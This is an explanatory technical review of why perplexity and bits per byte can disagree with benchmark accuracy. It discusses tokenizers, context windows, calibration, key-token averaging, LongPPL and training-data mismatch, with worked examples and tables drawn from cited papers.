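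Researchers often call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, argue that it isn't. Their test case is an untrained model, which gives roughly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the model's loss is log₂ V bits per token, and its bits per byte are

tokens per byte × log₂ V

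An untrained model that gives every token equal probability scores log₂ V bits per token, where V is the vocabulary size. Its score in bits per byte is log₂ V times the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary increases log₂ V but has longer tokens, so there are fewer of them per byte, and these two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the product was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, compared with 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. With Taylor and McCoy's token counts, an untrained model would score about 3.81 bits per byte on WikiText-2 with Mixtral's tokenizer (32,000 tokens) and 4.12 with Gemma 3's (262,144 tokens).

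Bits per byte is still a valid measure of prediction, because it correctly gives the number of bits that a model and its tokenizer together need to encode a text, and people use the two together. But part of the difference between two scores may come from the tokenizers. Bits per byte also counts only one way of splitting the text into tokens, although a model could usually produce the same string from several token sequences. Adding up the probabilities of all of them would be fairer, but Taylor and McCoy note that it takes far more computation.

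Schaeffer and Koyejo also show why a tokenizer can change the loss on a correct answer without changing accuracy. When a multiple-choice benchmark scores each option as a single string, the cost of the correct answer splits into two parts:

−log₂ P(correct answer) = −log₂ P(any of the options) − log₂ P(correct answer, given one of the options)

They call the first part the format term and the second the decision term. Since accuracy compares only the options, the format term doesn't affect it. Suppose a question about photosynthesis has two options, and two models give them these probabilities:

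| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "carbon dioxide" (correct) | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Probability of "oxygen" | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Format term | 4.64 bits | 2.64 bits |
| Decision term | 0.42 bits | 1.42 bits |
| Total cost of the correct answer | 5.06 bits | 4.06 bits |
| Model's choice | Right | Wrong |

Model 2 predicts the correct answer with fewer bits but still gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that, across 49 models trained with different tokenizers, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the format term.

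They then compared task scores with loss, in bits per byte, on each benchmark's own questions and answers. The 85 models had the same number of layers and the same training documents but different tokenizers. The Pearson correlation was −0.30 for GSM8K, −0.28 for HumanEval, −0.22 for the programming benchmark MBPP and +0.02 for BLiMP, which tests grammar. These correlations are weak. If lower loss reliably went with higher scores, they would be strongly negative, as they were among the models that Huang and colleagues compared.

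The correlation is weak partly because the scores are noisy and cover a narrow range. They varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs, which would hide a moderately strong correlation. But BLiMP had the least noisy scores and also the lowest correlation, so noise is probably not the only cause. Small differences in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers are therefore poor evidence about accuracy, even when they are good evidence about how well the models predict text.

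Changing the unit can't fix this, because Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can satisfy three conditions at once: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte meets the first two. Unigram-normalized loss, which compares a model with the frequencies of its own tokens, violates the second. In their comparison, choosing vocabularies by this loss and by bits per byte gave different results on the same data.

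### How evaluators divide a long text into windows

The WikiText-2 test split is longer than most models can read at once, so evaluators cut it into windows. The quickest way is to use windows that don't overlap, but then the model predicts the first tokens of each window badly because they have almost no context.

The alternative is to let the windows overlap. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* tests this on GPT-2 Large, which can read 1,024 tokens at a time. Each window starts 512 tokens after the previous one, so its first half repeats text from the previous window, and the evaluator scores only the second half. Every token scored after the first window has at least 512 tokens of context. GPT-2 Large's perplexity was 19.44 with separate blocks and 16.44 with overlapping ones. This 15% reduction is nearly as large as the one Taylor and McCoy's line predicts for doubling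 a model's parameters.

Moving the window one token at a time gives each token the most context but requires a separate model pass for every token. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes overlapping windows as a compromise between context and computation.

Window length has an effect of similar size. *Pruning Large Language Models to Intra-module Low-rank Architecture with Transitional Activations* (2024) gives WikiText perplexities for two pruned Llama models at three maximum lengths:

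| Model | 1K tokens | 2K tokens | 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 16.3 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 20.0 | 18.1 | 17.1 |

Increasing the context length from 1K to 4K tokens lowered both models' perplexities by about 15%. The larger model had the lower perplexity at every length, as we'd expect from two closely related models.

The choice of window is more likely to affect a ranking when the models have different context lengths. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (2022) compares versions of one architecture with contexts of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens on a test set of books. The longest-context version beat the shortest by 0.8 in perplexity when the window moved by 1,024 tokens at a time, but by 0.26 when the window moved by 16. Most of the 0.8 lead came from the step size, because with 1,024-token steps the shortest-context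 model had to predict many tokens with hardly any context, while the longest-context model rarely did.

*The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large collection of training text, compared GPT-2 in blocks of 1,024 tokens with GPT-3 in blocks of 2,048. The models share a tokenizer, but part of GPT-3's advantage must come from its longer blocks. Giving each model its maximum length is reasonable for measuring the best each can do, but comparing how well they use the same information requires blocks of the same length.

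Context windows with the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text. On WikiText-2, 2,048 tokens cover about 9,100 bytes with Llama 3's tokenizer and 8,000 with Mixtral's, so Llama 3 gets more text per window. Converting perplexity to bits per byte doesn't correct for this.

Recent papers don't use a common context length. *SchurQuant* (2026) and *Spectral-MoE* (2026) use windows of 2,048 tokens, and *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) uses 4,096. *ParoQuant* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 8,192 for Llama 3 and Qwen3 but 4,096 for Llama 2.

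### Start tokens, blank lines and markup

Many tokenizers have a special token that marks the beginning of a text. If the evaluator adds it, the model can predict the first real token, which then counts towards the loss. Without it, scoring starts at the second token. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) scored 20 models on medical text both ways, because one of them, Galactica, has no special tokens. For models such as Falcon-7B, which have special tokens but no designated start token, the researchers used the tokenizer's first special token instead.

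The first token is hard to predict, so counting it raises perplexity most in short texts. Suppose the loss is 8 nats on the first token and 2 nats on each of the others. Counting the first token then raises the perplexity of a 50-token text from 7.39 to 8.33, but that of a 2,048-token block only to 7.41.

Training a model with a start token can also change its score. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) compares models trained with and without one. On WikiText, the model trained without a start token had a lower loss after a standard amount of training (1.81 against 1.91 bits per byte), but a slightly higher loss after five times as much (2.34 against 2.30). Scores on six other benchmarks were similar either way. Because the effect reversed with longer training, these four runs don't support a general correction. With longer training, both kinds of model got worse on WikiText and better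 on the other benchmarks, which the paper attributes to the training data.

WikiText also has unusual formatting. Its makers split the text into words in advance, and even the raw version has spaces before punctuation, equals signs around headings, and marks such as "@-@" in place of a hyphen inside a word. Some of a model's loss comes from learning these conventions from the context. Older papers computed perplexity per pre-split word, and the text has fewer of these words than Llama 3 tokens. Computed that way, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity in Taylor and McCoy's test would be 8.9 instead of 6.4.

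The dataset is a list of lines, some of them empty, and evaluators have to decide how to join them. Hugging Face's example and *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* join them with two line breaks. *Spectral-MoE* keeps the empty lines and any special tokens, while *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* adds no start or end tokens.

Extra line breaks can lower perplexity because they are easy to predict. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 bytes, with a loss of 2 nats per token. Adding 50 line breaks with a loss of 0.01 nats each lowers the perplexity from 7.39 to 6.72, a fall of 9%. Bits per byte fall by only about 1%, because the line breaks add just 50 bytes to the 4,000. The effect on perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, since some have a single token for several line breaks in a row and others use one for each.

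*Spectral-MoE* and *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* drop the incomplete block at the end of the text. This matters less, because with 4,096-token blocks it removes at most 1.4% of the WikiText-2 test split.

Together, these choices produce different perplexities for the same uncompressed model. For Llama 2 7B on WikiText-2, Liang and colleagues report 5.12 and *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports 5.50. On C4, Liang and colleagues report the higher figure, 6.63 against 6.24, so a longer window in one of the two papers can't explain both gaps. *Float8@2bits* (2026) reports 6.98 on C4. The papers may also have used different pages from C4. The three C4 figures differ by up to 12%, more than the gap between Llama 1 7B and Llama 1 13B in *Float8@2bits*. A ranking assembled from several papers' baseline figures would therefore be unreliable.

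Accuracy also depends on how it is calculated, though less than perplexity does. On PIQA, *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* divides each option's log-probability by its number of tokens, while *SchurQuant* uses standard accuracy without length normalization. Both papers call the result zero-shot accuracy.

### Open models from different generations

The best comparisons come from papers that scored several generations of models themselves. *Float8@2bits* measures C4 perplexity and average accuracy over eight zero-shot tasks for the uncompressed Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, as a baseline for a compression method.

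The paper has no token counts for C4, so an exact conversion to bits per byte isn't possible. Llama 1 and 2 share a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the same size as Mixtral's. Mixtral's tokenizer splits WikiText-2 into 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's does. The third column uses that ratio to estimate each model's perplexity per Llama 3 token, which ranks the models in the same order as bits per byte.

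| Model | C4 perplexity | Estimate in Llama 3 tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 5.52 | 7.0 | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.82 | 5.8 | 73.8% |
| Llama 1 30B | 5.98 | 7.7 | 65.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.47 | 8.4 | 67.9% |
| Llama 1 13B | 6.61 | 8.6 | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.98 | 9.1 | 64.9% |
| Llama 1 7B | 7.08 | 9.3 | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.43 | 8.4 | 68.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the worst raw perplexity of the eight models, although only the two 70B models are more accurate. Perplexity and accuracy rank eight of the 28 model pairs in opposite orders, and six of those pairs include a Llama 3.1 model.

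Three of the eight disappear after conversion: the one between the two 70B models, and those between Llama 3.1 8B and the two older 7B models. Two more, between Llama 3.1 8B and the two 13B models, are too close to judge. Llama 3.1 was tested with windows of 4,096 tokens and the older models with windows of 2,048. If the longer windows lowered its perplexity by about 5%, as in the pruned models above, Llama 3.1 8B would have a perplexity of about 8.9 with the shorter windows, and both 13B models would rank ahead of it.

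The other three reversals all involve Llama 1 30B, which has lower loss but also lower accuracy than both 13B models and Llama 3.1 8B. The tokenizer can't explain the reversals with the 13B models, because they use the same tokenizer as the 30B model. It is odd for a 30B model to be less accurate than the 13B model from its own series, so I would want another evaluation of the 30B model before relying on these three reversals.

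Comparing models from different developers gives a very different result. *LogbQuant* (Bohn, Dippold and colleagues, 2026) scored Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on WikiText-2 in separate blocks of 2,048 tokens. The figures below are for versions with 8-bit weights, which performed almost as well as the originals in the paper's tests. Bits per byte are calculated using Taylor and McCoy's counts of bytes per token. ARC-Challenge and PIQA are both zero-shot.

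| Model | Perplexity | Bits per byte | ARC-Challenge | PIQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.88 | 0.62 | 52.6% | 79.4% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.32 | 0.68 | 45.8% | 76.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.26 | 0.74 | 62.1% | 79.5% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41 | 0.78 | 57.5% | 77.3% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.49 | 0.76 | 37.1% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.69 | 0.90 | 53.6% | 74.5% | 64.1% |
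| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.09 | 0.97 | 42.2% | 71.8% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.60 | 1.04 | 33.0% | 67.6% | 50.3% |

Within each model family, lower perplexity always goes with higher accuracy. In seven pairs of models from different families, the model with lower perplexity is less accurate. Converting perplexity to bits per byte leaves all seven pairs reversed and adds an eighth. Qwen3-8B has a slightly lower perplexity than Llama 3.2 1B, but its tokens are shorter, so the Llama model has lower bits per byte despite being 12 points less accurate. In two of the eight pairs the accuracy gap is about 1.4 points, which could be chance. In the other six it is between 3 and 12 points.

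The Qwen3 models in this table are probably post-trained, which can raise the loss on ordinary text. Liang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.24 for the base version of Qwen3-8B on WikiText-2, and a difference in window length is unlikely to explain the whole gap between that and 10.41.

Rankings can also change between corpora without post-training. In Liang and colleagues' results for base models, Llama 3 8B has a lower perplexity than the larger Qwen3-14B on WikiText-2 (5.54 against 5.70) but a higher one on C4 (7.10 against 6.54). Adjusting for Qwen's shorter tokens changes neither ranking. Each model kept the same tokenizer and window length in both tests, so the change of order must come from how well each model's training data matched the test text.

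## What an average over all tokens hides

Two models with the same tokenizer, window length and training corpus can still rank in opposite orders by perplexity and accuracy. Perplexity depends on how confident a model's predictions are as well as how often they are right, and it gives each of the few tokens that test a particular skill the same weight as any other token.

### Confidence and correctness

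Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse the simplest case, a question with two options. Suppose a model always gives its preferred option the same probability c, which is its confidence, and that its preferred option is correct a share a of the time. The correct option then has probability c when the model is right and 1 − c when it is wrong, so

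loss = −a ln(c) − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

| | Accuracy (a) | Confidence (c) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Model 2 | 85% | 99% | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| A coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 2.00 |

Model 2 answers more questions correctly but has the higher loss. Its correct answers add only 0.009 (0.85 × 0.010) to its average loss of 0.699. Its wrong answers each have a loss of 4.6 nats and add the other 0.691. A model that gives both options 50% every time would have a slightly lower loss.

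Setting the two losses equal gives the accuracy a′ that a model with confidence c′ needs in order to match an earlier model's loss L:

a′ = (L + ln(1 − c′)) ÷ (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′)

For Model 1's loss of 0.50, the formula gives:

| Confidence of the new model | Accuracy it needs to match Model 1 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 82.0% |
| 95% | 84.7% |
| 99% | 89.3% |
| 99.9% | 92.8% |

A less accurate model can also have a lower loss because it is more confident. A model that is always 60% confident and right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.55. A model that is always 80% confident and right only 77% of the time has a slightly lower loss, 0.54. Veličković and colleagues call this an "unjustified free lunch", because an underconfident model can lower its perplexity by becoming more confident while its accuracy falls.

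For a given accuracy, loss is lowest when a model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence equals its accuracy. If Model 2 were 85% confident, its loss would be 0.42 and it would beat Model 1. Dividing the log-odds of its answers by about 2.6 would achieve this without changing any answer, since the preferred option would stay ahead. Loss can therefore rank two models in the opposite order from accuracy because it depends on calibration, which accuracy doesn't measure.

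The formula is a simplification because real models are more confident on some questions than on others. Veličković and colleagues note that often no single value of c fits a real model's loss and accuracy. Pretraining minimizes this same loss, so it tends to produce well-calibrated predictions on text like the training data. Miscalibration should matter more when the test inputs differ from that text.

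To test this, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and measured each checkpoint's loss and micro-F1 on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every question has one answer.

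On the shorter strings, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, so loss was a good guide to which checkpoints scored higher. On the 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher loss tended to score higher. The checkpoint with the best score on long strings had one of the highest losses on them and was among the most confident checkpoints.

This result comes from one small model on a task that the researchers chose because transformers find it hard to extend to longer inputs. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are also similar, so 50 checkpoints provide less evidence than 50 independent models would. But the result matches the formula, and someone choosing a checkpoint by its perplexity on the long strings would have rejected the best one.

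### One wrong token in a long text

Averaging can also make an error almost invisible. Veličković and colleagues prove this for a copying task, in which a model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and must then reproduce the string exactly. They make four assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, with "compact" position embeddings. This is a mathematical condition on how the model represents the order of tokens, and most methods in common use meet it.
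- The model always outputs the most probable next bit.
- No probability ever reaches exactly zero, so a single mistake has a finite cost.
- There is some infinite string whose beginning the model copies correctly at every length, always giving the correct bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin.

Under these assumptions, at every sufficiently long length there is another string that the model fails to copy, even though its loss on that string is arbitrarily close to its loss on the string it copies correctly. If the model is completely certain when it copies the correct string, its loss on the strings it fails to copy approaches zero as they get longer.

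The proof uses an earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues that such a transformer gives nearly the same output for two long inputs if they end in the same symbol and differ in only a tiny share of their positions. Flipping one bit in the string the model can copy changes one position in a million if the string has a million bits, so the model still outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. It gets all the other bits right, and the loss averages the one mistake over the whole string.

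Suppose a model copies 1,000 bits and gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 at 999 positions but 0.001 at the other, where it outputs the wrong bit. That error adds 6.9 nats to the total loss, or 0.007 to the average. The average loss is 0.008 nats per bit and the perplexity is 1.008, very close to the perfect score of 1. The copy is still wrong, so a benchmark that requires an exact match would give it zero.

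Veličković and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, by asking it to copy strings of zeros and strings of zeros ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the model's predictions for the two kinds became more alike, and so did its losses. The probability of copying the all-zero string stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of copying the other one collapsed. The results were noisy because Gemma sometimes predicted a new line or the end of its turn too early, but the trend matched the theorem.

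The theorem proves less than the paper's title might suggest. It shows that such strings exist, not that they are common in any test corpus. It also concerns one model on two strings, so it doesn't prove that perplexity will rank two models wrongly. The fourth assumption is also strong, because real models have a maximum context length and rarely copy perfectly up to it. The theorem is useful here as a clear example of how a long average can hide a decisive mistake.

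### Most tokens do not test what benchmarks test

In the sentence "Plants absorb carbon dioxide through pores called stomata", a model can predict "dioxide" from the word before it, and "through" and "called" from ordinary English usage. Only predicting "carbon" and "stomata" depends much on knowing biology. A science benchmark would test those two words, but perplexity gives them the same weight as the other words.

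Suppose 2% of the tokens in a corpus depend on factual knowledge. Model A's loss is 0.5 nats lower than model B's on those tokens, and B's loss is 0.02 nats lower than A's on the other 98%. A's advantage contributes 0.010 nats to the average and B's contributes 0.020, so B has the lower perplexity. But on the tokens that depend on knowledge, A gives the correct token about 1.6 times as much probability as B does.

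Larger models usually do better on both kinds of token, which is probably why perplexity separates small models from large ones so well. The average is misleading when two models are being compared and each is better at a different kind of token.

The clearest evidence comes from research on long contexts, where a model has to use information from thousands of tokens earlier. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggested that perplexity may measure only how well a model uses nearby text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* They used LongEval, a benchmark in which the model must find one named line in a long list and report the number in it. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires the model to look back at the list.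 They computed perplexity separately for the number and for the rest of the answer, at prompt lengths from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Prompt length | Accuracy | Perplexity, answer tokens | Perplexity, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 2,000 | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B | 28,000 | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B | 2,000 | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
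| CLEX-7B | 3,000 | 34% | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| CLEX-7B | 4,000 | 84% | 1.23 | 2.17 |
| CLEX-7B | 28,000 | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Perplexity on the answer tokens rose whenever accuracy fell, including CLEX-7B's odd drop at 3,000 tokens. Perplexity on the other tokens hardly moved.

### LongPPL

Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues needed another way to find the tokens that matter. Their measure, LongPPL, works in three steps:

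1. A strong model, the evaluator, predicts every token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens.
2. A token counts as a key token if the full text raises its log-probability by more than 2 (multiplying its probability by more than 7.4) and if its probability with the full text is above e^−2, or 13.5%. The second condition removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full text.
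3. The perplexity of the model under test, computed on the key tokens alone, is its LongPPL.

On LongEval, where the answers are known, the first condition alone separated answer tokens from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and using both conditions raised this to 98.2%.

Fang and colleagues then scored nine models on 50 long government reports from a dataset called GovReport, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the evaluator, and compared the results with three long-context benchmarks:

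| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

These are Pearson correlations across nine models, so they need a magnitude of about 0.67 to be significant at the 95% level. The correlations for ordinary perplexity are therefore not significantly different from zero, while the magnitudes of LongPPL's are far above the threshold.

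| Model | Perplexity | Rank | LongPPL | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.59 | 1 | 1.99 | 1 |
| CLEX-7B | 4.04 | 2 | 3.28 | 8 |
| Yarn-7B | 4.06 | 3 | 3.47 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.14 | 4 | 2.48 | 3 |
| FILM-7B | 4.35 | 5 | 2.28 | 2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.82 | 6 | 2.66 | 4.5 |
| Yi-6B | 4.96 | 7 | 3.19 | 7 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 5.07 | 8 | 2.67 | 6 |
| Phi-3-small | 5.29 | 9 | 2.66 | 4.5 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.1. Differences between tokenizers explain part of the disagreement. The four models with the highest ordinary perplexity are the only ones with vocabularies of 64,000 tokens or more, and they probably have longer tokens too. So the comparison makes ordinary perplexity look somewhat worse than it is. But the other five models have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, and their order still differs between the rankings. CLEX-7B and Yarn-7B have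 lower perplexity than Mistral-7B and FILM-7B but much higher LongPPL.

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data in the same order with the same tokenizer, varying only details of the architecture. After 140 billion tokens of pretraining, they trained each model on another 10 billion tokens of longer texts to extend its context length. Scores on the long-context benchmark HELMET then ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

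Perplexity measured before the extension predicted these scores poorly. Bertsch and colleagues measured it on 11 held-out texts and report R², the share of the variation in scores that a straight line accounts for. WikiText was the best predictor, with an R² of 0.39, while academic texts and code had values between 0.01 and 0.20. The training loss on long texts at the end of the extension had an R² of only 0.06. Counting how many of four architectural features a model had, such as sharing parts of its attention mechanism to save memory, gave an R² of 0.67. By comparison, the correlation of −0.96 that Fang and colleagues found between LongPPL and the benchmarks they used corresponds to an R² of 0.92.

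The 26 models had very similar results on short texts, and this narrow range must weaken the correlations with perplexity. But a developer choosing between two architectures would consult perplexity in the same situation, and there it did not reflect differences of more than 20 points.

An average over all tokens can hide how well a model uses distant text, partly because few tokens depend on it. Fang and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 in log-probability from the long context. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) counted only tokens that were also easy to predict with the full text, which made up 1.42% of the tokens in 10,000 sequences from the same dataset. Improving by one nat on each of those tokens alone would lower a model's average loss by 0.014 and its perplexity by 1.4%.

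Distant text can help many tokens a little and a few tokens a lot, and the benchmarks mostly test those few. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that when the context was doubled, from starting lengths of 2,000 tokens and up, the loss fell on more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings, and on more tokens than it rose. That count includes improvements of any size, so a few tokens may still gain much more than the rest.

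Fang and colleagues also changed how much each token counts during training. Their LongCE loss multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of its probability with the full context to its probability with the short one, capped at 5. In one setting, a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned this way scored 46% on LongEval, against 24% for one fine-tuned with the ordinary loss. Both versions averaged 36.9% on six benchmarks with short prompts. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it comes from changing the emphasis on key tokens and measuring the effect on the long-context score.

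LongPPL's ranking of similar models depends on the evaluator, the model that picks the key tokens. Mistral-7B ranks ahead of Qwen2-7B when the evaluator is Qwen2-72B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B, but well behind when it is Mistral Large 2. If each model picks its own key tokens, all nine score between 1.64 and 1.92, and LongPPL no longer separates good models from bad. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that documents with fewer than 10 key tokens gave unstable results, and skipped them. It used C4 only to measure performance on short contexts, since many C4 pages are short.

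LongPPL also has no advantage where long context doesn't matter. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out reasoning steps with Gemma 3 4B. Two versions of LongPPL had Spearman correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity had 0.82.

Cutting off the earlier text is an easy way to find the tokens that depend on it. No equally simple test finds the tokens that depend on school science or common sense, so LongPPL can't repair perplexity for most benchmarks. Averaging over all tokens is also a problem outside long texts. For models that generate speech, *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) replaced perplexity over all tokens with measures that agreed better with human ratings. These measures also changed how the models compared, with the best model much closer to human speech.

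### Whether the difference falls on the decisive words

Some benchmarks compare two sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". If a model gives the correct sentence the lower perplexity, it is natural to assume that the difference comes from "herself" and "himself". *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption token by token.

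The study used four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, and five tasks: agreement between a name and a pronoun, whether a noun could sensibly do what the sentence describes, ambiguity, social stereotypes, and a control task with nonsense words. Each prompt contained a pair of sentences with a label for each, such as "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". The incorrect prompt swapped the sentences, so each had the wrong label. A model was right if it gave the correct prompt the lower perplexity. The study then measured how much of the difference between the two prompts fell on the decisive words.

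The decisive words sometimes accounted for the whole difference in perplexity on the ambiguity task, but for at most about half of it on the pronoun, noun and stereotype tasks. The full stops also contributed, especially on the stereotype task. Accuracy wasn't correlated with the decisive words' share of the difference, so a model could score well on a task even when most of the difference came from other tokens.

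Prins and colleagues conclude that models rely on cues other than the expected ones, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. First, swapping the two sentences changes the context of nearly every word after the first one, so some of the difference must fall on other words even in a model with perfect grammar. In the control task, a single real word among nonsense words should explain the whole difference, but it explained at most about 60%. Second, the researchers added up perplexities (one divided by the probability) instead of log-probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.001 therefore counts a hundred times as much as one with a probability of 0.1, so a few rare tokens can dominate the total, and the resulting shares are not shares of the loss.

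A lower perplexity on a whole text may come largely from better predictions of words unrelated to the skill being tested, even when the text is one of a pair designed to differ in one respect.

### A model that is mostly noise

In *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) give an extreme example of what an average can hide, crediting it to an earlier paper by van den Oord and Dambre. They were writing about image models, but the argument works equally well for text.

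Take a good language model p and a model q that produces random tokens. Build a third model that makes one choice at the start of each document: with a probability of 1% it uses p for the whole document, and with a probability of 99% it uses q. The probability it gives to a document x is

0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Suppose a combined model uses a language model p to write 1 in every 100 documents and writes gibberish for the other 99. The probability it assigns to any document x is at least 0.01 p(x), so its total loss on the document exceeds that of p by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Over 1,000 tokens this is less than 0.005 nats per token, which raises perplexity by less than 0.5%. Despite the gibberish, perplexity would rank the combined model almost level with p, and ahead of any ordinary model whose loss is 0.01 nats per token higher than that of p.

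The trick works only if the model makes the choice once per document. If it chose again at every token, each token could add 4.6 nats to the loss, and perplexity would be much higher. The trick also works less well on short texts, since 4.6 extra nats over 100 tokens would raise perplexity by up to 4.7%.

Theis and colleagues point out that such a model could still do well in applications. When the model reads a prompt, the prompt is evidence about which of the two parts is in use. The weight on the good part after a prompt x is

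σ(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose p has a loss of 2.5 nats per token and q picks evenly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives it a loss of 10.4. Each token of the prompt then adds about 7.9 to the log-odds in favour of p, while the starting deficit is only 4.6. After two tokens, the weight on p is above 99.9%. On a benchmark question, the combined model would answer almost exactly as p does, so its accuracy would be as good as its perplexity.

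The argument is therefore mainly a warning about free generation, where the model starts without a prompt. However, the reply assumes that the prompt can tell the two parts apart quickly. If q writes fluent text that is only a little worse than that of p, this takes much longer:

| Extra loss of q per prompt token | Weight on p after 2 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 50 tokens | After 200 tokens |
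|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 nats (random tokens) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 nat | 7% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 nats | 1% | 3% | 60% | over 99.9% |

If q is the fluent but slightly worse model, 97% of the weight would still be on q after a ten-token question. If q also tended to give wrong answers, the combined model would get short questions wrong and long ones right, while its perplexity on long documents stayed within 0.5% of p's. This could happen on zero-shot questions, which have no worked examples to lengthen the prompt. Nobody trains models by mixing them this way, so the example shows a limit on what perplexity can guarantee, not how often real models fail like this.

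## Training data that differ in content from the test corpus

A language model is best at predicting the kind of text it was trained on. If one model trained mostly on web pages and another mostly on textbooks, the web-trained model has a perplexity advantage on a test corpus of web pages, even if the other model answers more questions correctly. Data mismatch, a difference in content or date between a model's training text and the test text, can therefore make perplexity and task accuracy rank two models differently, even when they have the same tokenizer, window length and architecture.

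### Style tokens and knowledge tokens

Much of what a model learns from a corpus is specific to that corpus, such as its punctuation, its most common subjects, and the standard phrases at the foot of its pages. Here, style tokens are those whose prediction depends mainly on these patterns, and knowledge tokens are those whose prediction depends mainly on facts. Many tokens depend on both, but separating the two types simplifies the arithmetic.

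Suppose that 70% of the tokens in a test corpus are style tokens and 30% are knowledge tokens. Model A was trained on text much like the test corpus, and model B on text that looks different but contains more facts.

| | Share of test tokens | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style tokens | 70% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Knowledge tokens | 30% | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 2.30 | 2.39 |

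Model A predicts the test corpus better overall, with a perplexity of 10.0 against 10.9 for model B. But on the knowledge tokens, B gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability as A does, so B would probably do better on a test of facts.

The ranking depends on x, the share of knowledge tokens in the corpus. A's loss is lower than B's by 0.3(1 − x) − 0.4x, which is zero when x is 3/7, or about 43%. With a larger share, B would rank first.

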